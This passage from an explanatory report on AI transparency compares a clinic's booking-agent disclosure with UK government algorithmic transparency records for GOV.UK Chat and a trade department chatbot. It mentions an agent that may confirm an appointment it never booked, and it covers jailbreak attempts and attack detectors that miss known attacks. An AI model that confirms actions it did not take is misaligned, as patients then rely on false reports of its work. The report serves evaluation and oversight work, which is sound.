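| Every defense has evidence from this configuration | "The detector missed 20 of 200 known attacks in the vendor's test." | "The detector missed 23 of 200 known attacks on our own installation. Nobody tried adaptive ones." |
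| Someone named can observe every restriction | "The agent must not run without proper nursing cover." | "The agent must not run when no nurse has signed in, or when a message about a symptom has waited more than an hour. Ana Brandt checks." |
| No claim reaches beyond the population tested | "The agent handles 99 percent of patients' requests correctly." | "The agent handled 198 of 200 old requests in English correctly." |

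The statement passes all four, but some only narrowly. The difference between 20 and 23 missed attacks could easily be chance, so the clinic can learn little from its own test about whether the detector works worse there. The test does confirm that the detector was switched on. The restriction also needs to name a deputy for when Ana Brandt is on holiday.

The fourth check is the hardest to pass honestly, because the 200 old requests all came from patients who had managed to email the clinic and make themselves understood. The sample omits patients who gave up and phoned, or who never asked at all.

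Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) suggests what such a test can overlook. Healthwatch, which collects patients' views of health care in England, reviewed what people had told it about AI during 2025. Their experiences of AI in booking and medication requests were generally poor. One patient arrived for an appointment booked through an AI system and found that the practice had no record of it. Others said that AI receptionists on WhatsApp sometimes failed to pass on bookings. A blind patient reported that some chatbots don't work with screen-reading software, and a patient with learning and speech difficulties said that an AI system couldn't understand them as a person would.

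People are more likely to report a bad experience than an uneventful one, so these accounts don't show how often booking systems fail. They do suggest better tests. When the clinic replays old requests, it should check the calendar as well as the agent's reply, because the agent may confirm an appointment it didn't book. It should also ask a few patients with learning difficulties to write test messages. Until it does, the clinic has to keep disclosing in the statement that nobody has tested the agent with this group.

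### How a published government record compares

UK government departments already publish something similar. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), they must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) lists AI scheduling of medical appointments among its examples. The requirement covers central government, including its public-facing agencies, so a local clinic would publish a record only voluntarily. Departments and other bodies had published 125 records by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

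One of them describes GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the chatbot, published the record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. The chatbot takes no actions for its users, so it is simpler than the clinic's agent.

| Element | What GDS states | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions from GOV.UK content, makes no decisions | A list of topics it must not answer |
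| Users | Up to 2,000 app users in a four-week test | Who they are, and which groups it might serve badly |
| Defenses | Filters for personal data, a second check of each answer by an LLM, links to sources | Results for any of them |
| Residual risks | Inaccurate answers, and jailbreaking (getting output outside the intended use) | Severity and likelihood |
| Deployment restrictions | Access ends after the test | Any condition that would make staff stop it early |

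GDS does better than the clinic on some points. It gives the model's full identifier, including the date that marks the exact version, while the clinic has only the vendor's word for the version. GDS is also candid about jailbreaking. It reports that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and a separate security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but that neither could guarantee every attempt would fail.

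The Government Digital Service published the missing figures in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which reports that 90 percent of answers were accurate, that the chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope, and that it blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts in two pilots. The jailbreak count can include only attempts that somebody recognized.

The accuracy figure needs a severity rating beside it. GDS explains that an "inaccurate" answer often deals with only part of the question. An incomplete answer about apprenticeships may do no harm, but one that omits a condition for a benefit could cost somebody money. In the weeks after a quiet launch on March 26, 2026, people asked more than 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If all those questions were in scope, about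 1,300 answers were inaccurate.

The record also became outdated. GDS formally launched the chatbot for all users of its app on May 14, and Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported 563,000 registered users. In early June, the record still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 people. The UK government's guidance for public bodies, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends reviewing records every few months, but the chatbot can keep running if nobody does. GDS may need to revise the record again soon, because the government plans to give the chatbot "agentic loops" by March 2027.

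Most of these omissions come from the template, which covers risks and mitigations but not severity, likelihood or stop conditions. A new version, described in the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), suits LLMs and off-the-shelf tools better, but records that use it have the same gaps. A team that has its information ready usually needs only three to five hours to write a record, whereas the clinic had to run more than a thousand tests. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) classes the UK system as self-declared transparency without review or verification. That is slightly too harsh, because a central team reviews each record, though only for plain language and completeness. According to the guidance, this review is not an assurance exercise for the tool.

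A newer record, the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: AI Chatbot* from July 2026, has a different problem because it omits the risk of wrongly banning a user. It describes a chatbot for companies that runs on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and uses GPT-5. It lists three risks: users may enter personal data, the chatbot may answer irrelevant questions, and its answers may be inaccurate. However, the technical section mentions that the platform can also ask the website to lock out or ban a user, and the entry for appeals is "N/A".

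The clinic's trace table would not have caught this either, because it starts from risks already listed. It is safer to start from the agent's tools and ask what happens if it misuses each one. The clinic's agent can look up, book, move and cancel appointments, send replies, and alert a nurse. The statement has at least one risk for each of these except needlessly alerting the nurse. Too many needless alerts would slow her down when a patient with chest pain is waiting, so the clinic should add that risk.

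Someone who wants disclosure would find most of what they need in the clinic's statement, and could decide whether to phone instead by looking at which groups weren't tested and which symptoms the agent missed. Someone who expects a safety argument would ask for the missing reasoning, especially why 500 refused requests cover every way to reach another patient's record. Someone who trusts only certificates would see a clinic vouching for itself, though with specific results that an outside assessor could check by repeating the tests.
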